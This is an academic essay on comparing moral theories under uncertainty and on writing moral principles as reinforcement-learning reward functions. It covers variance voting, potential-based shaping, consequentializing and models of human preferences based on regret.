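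Two theories' agreement about some cases may not be enough to put them on a common scale. Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for the worse off than to equal benefits for the better off. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this could mean caring more than utilitarians do about the worse off, or caring less about the better off. In their example, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. Both theories hold that saving the two women is exactly twice as good as saving one, so we might take saving one as the common unit. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving one is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. If they are 64, it is worth about 0.54 to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian. The exchange rate between the theories nearly doubles from one age to the other,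 so this method doesn't yield a single common scale.

Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option in each decision as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad, so that the theories don't need a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent who has equal credence in two theories.

| Option | First theory | Second theory | Second theory, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
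| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With the numbers in the first two columns, C wins narrowly, with an average of 50 against 49.5 for B. After rescaling, B wins easily, with an average of 9 against 5 for each of the others. B seems a sensible compromise, since it is nearly the best option under both theories.

When there are only two options, however, Lockhart's rule ignores how much is at stake. In the promise case, it gives both theories a range of 1, so the options tie at equal credence, and otherwise the rule picks the option favored by the theory with more credence. The result is the same whether breaking the promise would spare someone a short walk or save her life.

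Equalising the ranges across all possible decisions, instead of within each one, would let some decisions count for more than others. MacAskill and colleagues object to this version with the case of Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives, and 1 per cent credence in an absolute prohibition on lying. If the two ranges are equal, one lie is as bad on the absolutist view as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian view. This version therefore implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 per cent.

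MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalising the variance instead, which is the average squared distance of a theory's numbers from their mean. A theory that puts nearly every option at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range, so this method shrinks its numbers. The researchers also derive the method from two definitions of an equal say. The first is based on how far a theory is from complete indifference between the options, and the second on how much a small increase in credence in the theory would improve the decision by that theory's own standard. They recommend the method only for theories that have no common scale.

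### Voting on runaway trolleys

In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman tried such methods on trained agents in four small gridworlds, where an agent moves from square to square. A trolley is about to hit a number of people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander by standing on a switch. In some versions, the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only people the agent harms by intervening.

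In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program with an equal budget of votes. The programs cast votes for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting by credence. Each program learns to vote for the best result by its own theory. Multiplying all that theory's numbers by a positive number, such as 10, doesn't change the best way to vote, so the units don't matter.

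With a single decision, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were in danger, because each program spent its whole budget on its highest-ranked action. When the same budget had to cover two decisions, and the stakes of the second were still unknown, the programs saved some votes if the first was less serious.

Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one gridworld, pushing the man scored −1 on the utilitarian theory and −4 on the deontological one. Diverting the trolley towards two people scored −2 and −1, and doing nothing scored −X and 0, where X was the number of people on the main track. The agent almost never diverted the trolley, though this looks like a reasonable compromise when X is large. With variance voting, in which the programs cannot vote tactically, the agent diverted the trolley whenever the credences were fairly close. Variance voting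 also gave more weight to utilitarianism as X rose. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged each theory's variance over the states the agent encountered, so a decision with many lives at stake could still count for more than one with few.

Adding a "doomsday" action exposed the weakness of variance voting. The action scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. The −300 greatly increases the utilitarian variance, so the difference between one death and several shrinks after rescaling. If five people are on the track and the variance is calculated from this decision alone, diverting the trolley wins only when the credence in utilitarianism is above about 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the doomsday action.

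The method is also somewhat circular, because the variance depends on which states the agent visits, and those depend on the policy that the variance helps to choose. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example where the process never settles, though it did settle in their experiments. Once it settles, the agent in effect maximises a single reward function, in which each theory's reward is multiplied by its credence and divided by its standard deviation. Ecoffet and Lehman do not claim that either method is best, and they suggest that researchers could instead ask people for judgements and infer a common scale from them.

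### A theory and its amplified copy

All these methods assume that theories do not already share a scale. MacAskill and colleagues think some obviously do. For example, one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another counts all sentient creatures. On the first, a world with 100 humans is worth 100, and adding 800 animals makes no difference. On the second, the animals raise its value to 500. If we equalise the ranges, the 100 humans are worth only 20 on the second theory. A person who became convinced that animals matter would then have to conclude that humans matter much less than she had thought.

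MacAskill and colleagues' most important example concerns what they call an amplified theory, which gives the same ranking as another theory but makes every difference larger. Sophie begins by believing that the welfare of her family and friends counts for more than that of strangers. Suppose a friend's welfare counts for 10 and a stranger's for 1. She then decides that everyone counts equally. She might think that friendship never added any value, so everyone counts for 1, which they call Benthamite utilitarianism. Or she might think that she has the same relationship to everyone as to her friends, so everyone counts for 10, which they call kinship utilitarianism.

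Sophie will do the same things and rank all wrong acts the same way whichever view she is certain of. The two views therefore pass the situation, transfer and ranking tests, but they fail the explanation test, because only kinship utilitarianism explains the value of helping someone partly by a relationship. MacAskill and colleagues add that different feelings would be fitting under each view. Sophie might be disappointed to learn that her friends matter no more than strangers do, whereas learning that kinship utilitarianism is true might give her a sense of wonder and connection.

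Once Sophie is uncertain, the difference affects what she should do. If she has 20 per cent credence in kinship utilitarianism and 80 per cent in a non-consequentialist theory, she should follow the utilitarian recommendation more often than if the 20 per cent were in Benthamite utilitarianism.

Someone who thinks a moral theory is just its ranking will deny that there are two theories here. MacAskill and colleagues compare this with a dispute about mass. Comparativists hold that the basic facts about mass are relations, such as one thing being heavier than another, so a world where everything had twice its actual mass would be no different from ours. Absolutists hold that each object has its own amount of mass, so the two worlds would differ. Similarly, MacAskill and colleagues hold that each option has its own amount of choiceworthiness, and that we can compare these amounts across theories.

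MacAskill and colleagues report in a footnote Christian Tarsney's objection that two people could have the same credences in the same kinds of theory, except that every theory the first person considers is an amplified version of the second person's. Nobody, the objection goes, could be confident of having the right version out of infinitely many. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that the amounts of choiceworthiness in the actual world help to determine which amounts our beliefs are about. The objection seems stronger given that multiplying all the theories by the same positive number multiplies every expected choiceworthiness by it too. Only the ratios between theories' scales affect what an uncertain ideal agent should do, so the two people, if they were ideal agents, would make the same choice in every situation.

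Other philosophers try to compare theories using a part they share. Tarsney proposes that, other things being equal, two theories that both value beauty give equally strong reasons to promote it. MacAskill and colleagues test this idea with three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each unit had the same worth on every theory, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney's full account avoids this contradiction by requiring anyone with credence in all three theories to have a belief that explains the mismatch. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes the theories are comparable, which a sceptic denies.

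If amplified copies are separate theories, an agent also has to divide its credence among them, and a small chance of a large scale can determine what it should do. Suppose the agent with the promise has equal credence in the two principles, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that the second, if true, is an amplified version with numbers 11 times as large. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, so the agent should break the promise. MacAskill and colleagues suggest changing one's earlier beliefs as little as possible, which gives Sophie reason to consider the Benthamite and kinship versions but not one on which strangers matter a million times more than she had thought. That advice is less useful to someone with no earlier view. In *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) warns against drawing simple practical conclusions from moral uncertainty, partly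 because people can reasonably accept different comparisons between theories.

### Which changes a social principle ignores

Economists face the same problem when they combine the interests of different people. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) and later papers, Amartya Sen classified principles for ranking social outcomes according to which changes to people's utilities leave the ranking the same. For example, one policy might leave two people with utilities of 10 and 3, while another leaves both at 6. The table shows each policy's score and which policy is better under utilitarianism, maximin (which counts only the worst-off person's utility) and a prioritarian view that adds up the square roots of the utilities.

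| Change to the utilities | Total | Lowest level | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | first, 13 to 12 | second, 6 to 3 | second, 4.90 to 4.89 |
| add 4 for the second person | first, 17 to 16 | first, 7 to 6 | first, 5.81 to 5.61 |
| triple the second person's | second, 24 to 19 | first, 9 to 6 | second, 6.69 to 6.16 |
| triple both people's | first, 39 to 36 | second, 18 to 9 | second, 8.49 to 8.48 |

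Adding a different constant to each person's utilities doesn't change the utilitarian ranking of the two policies, because it changes both totals by the same amount. Utilitarianism therefore requires only a common unit for comparing gains and losses. Maximin and the prioritarian view also require knowing who is worse off, so adding these constants can reverse their rankings. Tripling the second person's utilities happens not to change the prioritarian ranking, but halving them would reverse it.

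The credence-weighted sum combines theories the way utilitarianism combines people's welfare. This is why adding 100 to the second principle's numbers had no effect on the promise, while doubling them did. MacAskill and colleagues similarly classify moral theories by whether we can compare their units, their levels, both or neither.

If people's utilities were multiplied together instead of added, the scale of each person's utilities would not affect which policy is better. The products for the two policies are 30 and 36, and tripling the second person's utilities raises them to 90 and 108, so the second policy stays better. But the ranking would now depend on where each person's zero is set. Adding 4 to the second person's utilities changes the products to 70 and 60, so the first policy becomes better.

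Sen also showed that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when each person's utilities have their own scale and constant. With three or more options, no general rule for ranking them can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator. A voting rule for theories that ignores every theory's scale and constant must also give up one of these conditions. Variance voting gave up the second when the doomsday action changed the choice between two other actions.

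Sen criticised a rule for people that is equivalent to Lockhart's, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. MacAskill and colleagues quote him as pointing out that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting the worst option at 0 and the sum of all the options' values at 1.

### Whether choices between lotteries measure welfare

John Harsanyi thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities could support utilitarianism. In 1955 he proved that if each person's preferences and the moral ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the moral ranking ranks two lotteries equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, then the moral ranking follows a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not require equal weights, and the weights depend on the scale used for each person's utilities. Tripling one person's utilities and dividing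 her weight by three gives the same ranking.

Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not show that the numbers in his sum measure welfare. The numbers represent people's preferences between lotteries. Suppose that people have definite amounts of welfare but are cautious, and choose the lottery with the highest expected square root of welfare. They are then indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 16, and their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the square roots of their welfare. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum ranks a policy that leaves two people at 6 each above one that leaves them at 10 and 3, although the second has the higher total welfare. This ranking is prioritarian, even though all his premises are true in this case.

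Hilary Greaves defended Harsanyi in "A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism" (2017) by arguing that ordinary talk of well-being was never precise enough to pick out one quantity that the utilities might fail to measure. If so, we can legitimately use the utilities to make the idea precise. Her reply is persuasive if we have no other way to say that one benefit is twice as large as another. But someone who thinks we can judge this directly, without considering risk, will still find the objection sound.

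The dispute also affects what we can conclude from a reward function inferred from someone's choices between lotteries. Her preferences may show that abandoning a job lies a tenth of the way from declining it to finishing it. We can then predict which gambles she will take, but we need a further argument to show that abandoning the job also lies a tenth of the way between the other two in moral value.

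### Scale in the behaviour of agents that make mistakes

Even with a single principle, scale can affect behaviour if the agent tends to choose better acts but doesn't always do so. In the Boltzmann model with carefulness β = 1, an agent chooses the better of two acts 73 per cent of the time if their advantages differ by 1. If we triple all the rewards, the difference becomes 3 and the agent chooses the better act 95 per cent of the time. Tripling β instead has the same effect.

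An agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness is sensitive to the scale of the reward for the same reason as the agent with the promise. It combines two aims, and multiplying only one of them changes the balance between them.

Scale can also change the advice an actualist should give. Suppose that accepting a task and finishing it is worth 10, accepting and abandoning it is worth 9, and declining it is worth 9.8, with no discounting. An agent with β at 1 will finish 73 per cent of the time, so accepting is worth about 9.73, and an actualist will tell the agent to decline. If we triple the rewards and leave β at 1, the agent will finish 95 per cent of the time. Accepting is then worth about 29.86 and declining is worth 29.4, so the actualist will tell the agent to accept. An ideal agent does best by accepting and finishing in both cases.

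## Scoring outcomes or scoring acts

A task's optimal value function can serve as the potential. Ng and colleagues recommended this choice because it leaves an agent very little to learn. Applied to a reward function that expresses a moral principle, this potential removes the credit for good results and leaves only penalties for wrong acts.

### A principle that only charges for wrong acts

In the two-step task, V* is 9 at the start, 10 once the job has begun and 0 in the terminal state, so it meets the condition on terminal states. With V* as the potential, beginning the job earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 and declining it earns 1 − 9 = −8. Finishing earns 10 − 10 = 0, and abandoning earns 2 − 10 = −8.

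The original rewards measured how well the walker fares. Under the new ones, setting out and bringing her safely down both earn 0, so a guide who does everything right receives no penalty and no reward. The policies still rank in the same order. From the start, beginning and finishing is worth 0, beginning and abandoning is worth 0.9 × (−8) = −7.2, and declining is worth −8. Each value is 9 lower than under the original rewards.

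This works for any task. The shaped reward for a transition is R(s,a,s') + γV*(s') − V*(s). Averaged over the possible results of the action, the first two terms come to Q*(s,a), by the definition of Q*. The last term is the same whatever the result. So

expected shaped reward = Q*(s,a) − V*(s),

which is the advantage of the action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, make the same observation and call such a reward "highly shaped", because an agent can see the right act from the next reward alone.

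When outcomes depend on chance, the shaped reward equals the advantage only on average. Suppose crossing a river brings 10 or 0 with equal chances, and turning back brings 3. Crossing is the right choice because it averages 5, so V* is 5. After shaping, a successful crossing earns 5, a failed one earns −5, and turning back earns −2. A guide who tries to cross and fails gets the lowest score although he chose correctly. Redistribution over results can replace the 5 and the −5 with their average, 0, without changing the order of policies. Someone who thinks bad luck can add to a person's guilt will want to keep the −5, while someone who thinks only the decision counts will prefer the 0.

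An agent that looked only at the next reward declined the job in the original task, because declining gave 1 and beginning gave 0. With the new rewards it begins the job, because beginning gives 0 and declining gives −8. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that if the highest reward available in every state is 0, the optimal acts are exactly those with a reward of 0. The total reward can then never exceed 0, and an agent gets 0 by choosing such an act every time.

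The discount factor therefore no longer affects which acts are right. Under the original rewards, declining becomes the better choice if γ is below 0.1, since finishing is then worth less than 1 at the start. Under the new rewards, beginning is right for any γ. But the principle still contains a hidden assumption about how much later goods count, because whoever calculated the charge of 8 for declining used a γ of 0.9.

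### Giving a theory a counterpart

Moral philosophers have a similar project, called consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* defines act-consequentialism broadly, as the view that an act is right ultimately because no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Consequentializing another theory means finding a ranking of outcomes that, together with act-consequentialism, gives the same or nearly the same verdicts as that theory in every possible world.

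Jamie Dreier described a method for this in 1993. It counts any feature of an act that is relevant under the theory as a feature of the act's consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, then one bad consequence of breaking a promise is that someone has broken a promise. *Going Algorithmic* (Baumann 2025), a chapter of *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, divides the method into two steps. The first is to let an outcome cover everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself.

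The second move consequentializers make is to rank outcomes separately for each person. If Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own, many people think he should keep it, although two broken promises seem worse than one. We could give Abe's promise more weight than the other two together, but then Bert would have to break his own promise if that helped Abe keep his. With separate rankings, the outcome in which Abe keeps his promise is better relative to Abe, and the one in which Bert keeps his is better relative to Bert.

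Reward functions allow both moves, since they can depend on the action and each one belongs to a single agent. The desertion principle took 7 off the reward for leaving the walker at the hut. We can read that as a penalty for a wrong act or as the badness of an outcome in which a guide has deserted someone. If the guide's table has no entries for desertions by other guides, he will not desert his own walker to prevent two desertions by others. He may still desert one walker today to avoid deserting two tomorrow, since a penalty of 7 now is smaller than two penalties of 7 at the next step, which total 12.6 after discounting. Baumann notes that consequentializers face the same problem and respond by making the ranking relative to times as well as persons.

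Douglas Portmore's Deontic Equivalence Thesis holds that every remotely plausible nonconsequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. A limited version for rewards has a short proof, which assigns a reward of 0 to each act the theory permits in a given state and −1 to each act it forbids. If every state offers at least one permitted act, the result that Knox and colleagues proved implies that the permitted acts are exactly the optimal ones. If the theory forbids the guide to desert one walker today, he gets −1 for doing so, and avoiding two desertions tomorrow cannot make up for it, because he can always get 0 by doing something permitted at each step.

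This construction cannot handle verdicts that depend on something the states leave out, such as the rule that drivers must keep to one side of the road. It also excludes dilemmas in which every available act is wrong, because with finitely many acts, at least one of them always has the highest value. Campbell Brown raised dilemmas as an objection to consequentializing. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, while Martin Peterson would let the outcomes rank in a circle, so that each is worse than some other. Peterson's solution does not work for rewards, because expected returns cannot rank in a circle.

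A table of zeros and minus ones looks more like a list of commandments than like consequentialism. Baumann discusses such lists as part of deontologizing, the reverse of consequentializing, which gives a consequentialist theory a counterpart that judges acts directly. Benjamin Sachs suggested writing one "DO" or "DON'T" for each verdict. Paul Hurley suggested in 2013 copying the whole ranking of outcomes as a ranking of acts. Shaping with V* is closer to Hurley's suggestion, because it records how bad each wrong act is. Baumann also adds a claim about what makes the acts right, since without one the result would be only a list. Portmore's example is a Kantian who says that we treat humanity as an end in itself exactly when we give equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximising total utility.

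Shaping can also turn scores for acts into scores for outcomes, as consequentializing does. We give each situation any value, with zero for terminal states. Each act's new score is its old score plus the value of the situation it leaves, minus γ times the value of the situation it leads to. The table shows the results for two choices of values.

| State | Action | Scores for acts | Rewards if the start is worth 9 and having begun 10 | Rewards if both are worth 100 |
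|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | begin | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Start | decline | −8 | 1 | 92 |
| Begun | finish | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Begun | abandon | −8 | 2 | 92 |

The first choice restores the original rewards. Under the second, even desertion earns a large reward, though 8 less than it should. All three columns rank policies in the same order, so the scores for acts are compatible with any assignment of values to the two situations.

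### Two notations or two theories

Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) reports his example of two people who care about equality. One says that equality makes an outcome good and so helps to make the act that produces it right. The other, following John Rawls, says that equality helps to make the act right but does not make the outcome good. Dreier expects them to realise quickly that they do not disagree, because he suspects that we have no idea of a good outcome that could differ from our idea of what to choose. He traces this suspicion to Philippa Foot.

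His view is plausible for the desertion principle, where "desertion is wrong" and "it is bad that a guide has deserted someone" both take 7 off the same entry. The temperature comparison works less well for outcome scores and act scores. A fixed formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but to convert act scores to outcome scores we also need the value of every situation, which the act scores do not contain. Dreier has to show that those values have no content of their own, because otherwise the two kinds of score are not just different notations for the same thing.

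Portmore accepts the equivalence of verdicts but rejects this conclusion. He consequentializes because he finds consequentialism attractive, especially the idea that we may always bring about the outcome we have most reason to prefer. He wants to keep that idea without utilitarianism's unwelcome verdicts, such as that we may kill an innocent person for a slightly larger total of pleasure. Schroeder points out that the two projects are incompatible, because if a theory and its counterpart are the same theory, the counterpart cannot be more attractive.

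Schroeder identifies a third, pragmatic motive. Seth Lazar, for example, puts his nonconsequentialist theory into consequentialist form so that he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when information is incomplete. He does not claim that the theory is really consequentialist. Writing a moral principle as a reward function so that a program can follow it is most like this third project. It has the same drawback, which Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele concede for their own models. We can use the model to work out what to do, but it may misrepresent or obscure why we should do it.

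Schroeder argues, against Dreier, that goodness can be one of several things that make an act worth choosing. He borrows an example from Robert Nozick, a theory on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but must never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, whereas the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. This difference gives someone who holds the theory a good reason to call only the happiness goodness. A single reward total would not show the difference, as with the broken promise.

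Frances Kamm's view creates a similar difficulty. She bases constraints on the inviolability of persons, a moral status that nobody's conduct can increase or reduce. A consequentialist version of her view can treat violations as bad, but Schroeder argues that this is not the same as valuing inviolability.

Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Shyam Nair, uses the dispute about Professor Procrastinate. Actualists and possibilists can agree on how good every outcome would be and still disagree about whether he ought to accept the review. So "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" seem to be different ideas, but Dreier needs them to be the same.

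Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, denies that the verdicts always match. He argues that Aristotelian and Kantian theories judge some acts partly by people's reasons for doing them. In an example from Derek Parfit, a vicious gangster pays for his coffee. A virtuous person also pays, but only she does it because she ought to. On these theories both do the right thing but only she acts rightly, and Hurley counts this as a verdict on the act. A ranking of outcomes must include her reasons to reproduce that verdict, but Hurley argues that the result is then just the original theory and no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

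The reward table for the guide has the same gap. A guide who brings the walker down because he cares about her and one who does it for a tip make the same transition, so both earn 10. We could split finishing into two actions, "finish out of concern" for 10 and "finish for the tip" for 4. Shaping with V* would then give the second guide −6. But this treats a motive as something an agent can choose, like a route. Some philosophers would avoid the problem by saying that the difference lies in the guides' characters rather than their acts. If Hurley is right, the gap affects outcome scores and act scores equally, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

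Baumann accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the copying succeeds, but he rejects the conclusion some philosophers have drawn from it, that we are all consequentialists now. He uses an analogy from Brown. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue and he builds a blue replica next door, your house is still red. Likewise, producing a consequentialist counterpart to a Kantian theory doesn't change the Kantian theory.

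Dreier's view is harder to dismiss, because two theories that agree in every possible world may seem to describe the same property of acts. Baumann replies that explanation, unlike agreement, has a direction. Perhaps an act treats someone as an end in itself if and only if it has the highest-ranked outcome. A Kantian will say the act is right because it treats the person as an end, and a consequentialist will say it is right because of its outcome. At most one of these can be the basic explanation. Baumann concludes that the verdicts underdetermine the choice of theory, much as the same observations can fit two incompatible scientific theories. He presents his case as tentative and returns to Dreier's view later in the book.

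He finds the case for a real disagreement stronger when a theory about outcomes is copied as a theory about acts. Consequentializers stretch the notion of a consequence, so a Kantian might accept their conclusions as harmless. A deontologized utilitarianism starts from consequences in the ordinary sense and adds an ordinary Kantian explanation, so it is difficult to regard it as the same view as the original utilitarianism. Shaping the welfare principle with V* also starts from ordinary consequences, namely how the walker fares, but it supplies only the scores, not an explanation. Someone could adopt the scores as a convenient summary of the outcomes without disagreeing with the welfare principle about anything.

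The order of calculation doesn't settle which explanation is correct either, because we can calculate the penalty for declining from the values of outcomes, or start with the penalty and add values for situations. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that we should think a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong, and that consequentialists have this backwards. Consequentializers say their opponents have it backwards.

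### Whether the act scores depend on the outcome scores

Working out that the penalty for declining should be 8 requires knowing V* at the start, which requires assigning a value to every outcome and solving the task. Solving the task already identifies the right acts, so a reward built this way seems to add nothing.

Critics make the same complaint about copied moral theories. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, the next chapter of his book, Baumann borrows the term "parasitic" from the philosophers of science Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, who use it for a theory that depends entirely on another theory to explain and predict anything. In a 2013 article, Hurley writes that the ranking of outcomes in a consequentialized theory may be "an explanatory fifth wheel". The original theory determines which acts are right, and someone then arranges the ranking to match.

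Baumann replies that the dependence mainly concerns how we find out what the theory implies. Anyone who sets out to copy a theory must look up its verdicts, but someone else might have reached the same verdicts without looking them up. They could use a method Portmore describes, adjusting their judgments about acts and about outcomes in light of each other until they fit together. The dependence would then be a feature of the copying procedure and not of the resulting theory.

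Nearly the same reply applies to act scores. A program can estimate advantages directly from people's comparisons of conduct, without representing V* or the original rewards. An experienced guide might also judge, without calculating anything, that abandoning a walker is as bad as never setting out.

However, consequentializers and deontologizers claim agreement in every possible world, which is much harder to achieve than agreement on one set of scores. Suppose someone reaches the charges of 0 and 8 independently. In fair weather she agrees with the welfare principle. In the storm, taking the walker on is worth −1, so the welfare principle makes it right to leave the walker at the hut, but a fixed list would still charge 8 for doing so. To always agree with the welfare principle, she must change her charges by exactly the right amount whenever the walker's prospects change. If she believes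 that respect for persons consists in giving everyone's interests equal weight, she has her own reason for those changes, and Baumann's reply applies to her. Without such a reason, only copying or an enormous coincidence could explain why she always agrees.

In another way, the shaped reward depends less on its original than a copied theory does. A philosopher who copies a theory must get each verdict right. With shaping, an inaccurate estimate of V* still leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided that we apply it as a potential. Only the zero scores for optimal acts require the exact V*. The theorem guarantees that the shaped version shares the welfare principle's verdicts, so we don't need to check them.

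Baumann does not want to rely entirely on such procedures. He thinks people will remain suspicious of anything so simple and powerful until philosophers find cases of agreement that nobody constructed for the purpose. His main candidate is Parfit's *On What Matters*, which argues at great length that the best versions of three traditions converge. The welfare principle's counterpart took no comparable work to find, so it is weaker evidence that anyone seriously holds both views.

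### When every situation is equally good

Shaping changes the value of each situation from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). If Φ equals V*, the best achievable value becomes zero everywhere. Suppose a guide may find the walker either unhurt or with a broken ankle, and the best he can achieve is worth 10 in the first case and 3 in the second. Under the outcome scores, the second situation is worse by 7. Under the act scores, both are worth 0, because a guide who does his best for an injured walker has done nothing wrong. Most people would say it is better if she is unhurt, and a principle that does not distinguish the two situations appears to have lost something important.

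A defender of act scores might reply that they do reflect the comparison between situations when someone can act on it. Suppose that in the morning a friend can lend the walker good boots or keep them, and that the walker will break her ankle without them. Neither choice earns a reward in itself. Lending the boots is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and keeping them is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the act scores are 0 for lending and −6.3 for keeping. The gap of 6.3 is the difference of 7 between the two situations, discounted by one step. In general, if two acts earn the same reward and lead with certainty to two different situations, their advantages differ by γ times the difference in V*. Any comparison of situations that can affect a choice will therefore appear as a negative score for some earlier act, once the model includes that act.

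This is correct, but no one could work it out from the guide's list of charges alone. The list contains a 0 for doing the best thing in either situation, and nothing in it implies that a broken ankle is worse than a sound one. To extend the list to the friend's choice, we need to know how the walker would fare. So anyone who gives this reply is defending a principle on which we calculate new charges from the values of outcomes whenever a new choice arises, and such a principle still depends on comparing situations.

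Adding a choice can also distort the comparison. Suppose five people will die unless a rockfall kills one other person first. A bystander may reasonably hope for the rockfall and also believe it would be wrong to start one. If the model lets her start it, that act receives a penalty for killing, and its total score no longer shows how she ranks the two situations. The act scores recover her ranking only if she can choose between the situations in some way that adds no penalty of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a similar gap between what one person ought to do and what another may rightly prefer. If Sergio can rescue only one of two groups, a parent may think he ought to save the larger group and yet be right to prefer that he save the smaller one, which includes her child.

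We also judge situations that nobody could have influenced. For example, we think it would have been better if fewer people had died in an epidemic that happened long before anyone understood infection. We can imagine a person with the power to prevent the epidemic, but to decide what that person should have done, we would have to rely on the judgment that fewer deaths are better.

Schroeder suggests that goodness may have a role in assessing attitudes such as desire, hope and regret, as well as any role it has in choosing acts. If so, a principle on which all situations are equally good gives the wrong guidance about what to hope for, even though its guidance about acts always matches the welfare principle's. Dreier would see no loss here, since he doubts that the goodness of an outcome means anything beyond its bearing on choice. The difference between the two principles matters only if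 moral principles should guide what we are glad or sorry about as well as what we choose.

For people who make mistakes, the act scores do rank situations, but oddly. If a guide is certain to abandon the job, having begun it is worth −8 to him, because he will commit one wrong. If his only option with an injured walker is to take her to the hut, he cannot do anything wrong, so finding her injured is worth 0. The act scores therefore rank his situation as better if she has broken her ankle. A person whose only moral aim was to avoid wrongdoing might accept that ranking, but anyone who cared about the walker would not.

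### Judging by summed reward or by regret

Experiments can test whether people judge conduct by its results or by how far it falls short of the best available. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two models of how a person chooses between short fragments of behaviour. In the usual model, people tend to prefer the fragment with the higher sum of rewards, while in the alternative they tend to prefer the one with less regret. Regret adds up how far each act falls short of the best one, so it is the sum of the act scores with the sign reversed.

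In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. It takes two steps towards the goal in one fragment and two steps away from it in another. The rewards in each fragment sum to −2, so the usual model predicts no preference. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first fragment, as most readers surely do. In a second example, one car is about to crash into a wall but has not yet lost any reward, while another escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little. The usual model predicts that people will prefer the car about to crash, and the regret model predicts the opposite.

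The guide's task shows that neither model is obviously right. In one fragment the guide sets out, which earns 0, and in another he declines, which earns 1. With the amount of error that the researchers assume, a judge who sums rewards prefers the fragment in which he declines about 73 per cent of the time. A judge who goes by regret almost always prefers the one in which he sets out, as most people would. But when the choice is between a fragment in which he sets out and one in which he brings the walker home, the judge who goes by regret is indifferent, because both have zero regret. The judge who sums rewards strongly prefers the one in which he brings the walker home, and many people would agree.

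Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants compared fragments of a delivery agent's route across a grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for running into a sheep, and either event ended the task. An ordinary step earned −1 on a white road and −2 on brick. The regret model predicted people's preferences better than the summed-reward model did, and reward functions learned with it produced policies that served people's interests better.

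This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a fragment, but it does not show that they score acts instead of outcomes. The delivery task involved no chance, and in such tasks, without discounting, the regrets telescope in the same way as shaping bonuses:

regret = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V*(last state)].

A participant who cared only about results could therefore give the same answers as one who judged decisions, as long as she took into account where the agent started and what it could still achieve at the end. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they do. Cases involving chance would show which way a participant was judging. In the river example, someone judging decisions prefers the guide who crossed and failed, since only that guide chose correctly, while someone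 judging results prefers the guide who turned back.

Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies. Fragments with zero regret consist entirely of optimal acts and are preferred to all others, so the comparisons show which acts are optimal. Comparisons based on summed reward are not always enough. For example, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 alters no comparison between fragments of equal length, but it makes an agent avoid the goal instead of seeking it. Comparisons based on regret do change, because regret depends on which acts are optimal.

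Shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so judgments based on regret cannot show which potential someone has added. Comparisons of fragments of behavior can show it only if the judge sums rewards. If people judge by regret, even unlimited comparisons of conduct cannot tell us whether they hold the welfare principle or its counterpart that only penalizes wrong acts.

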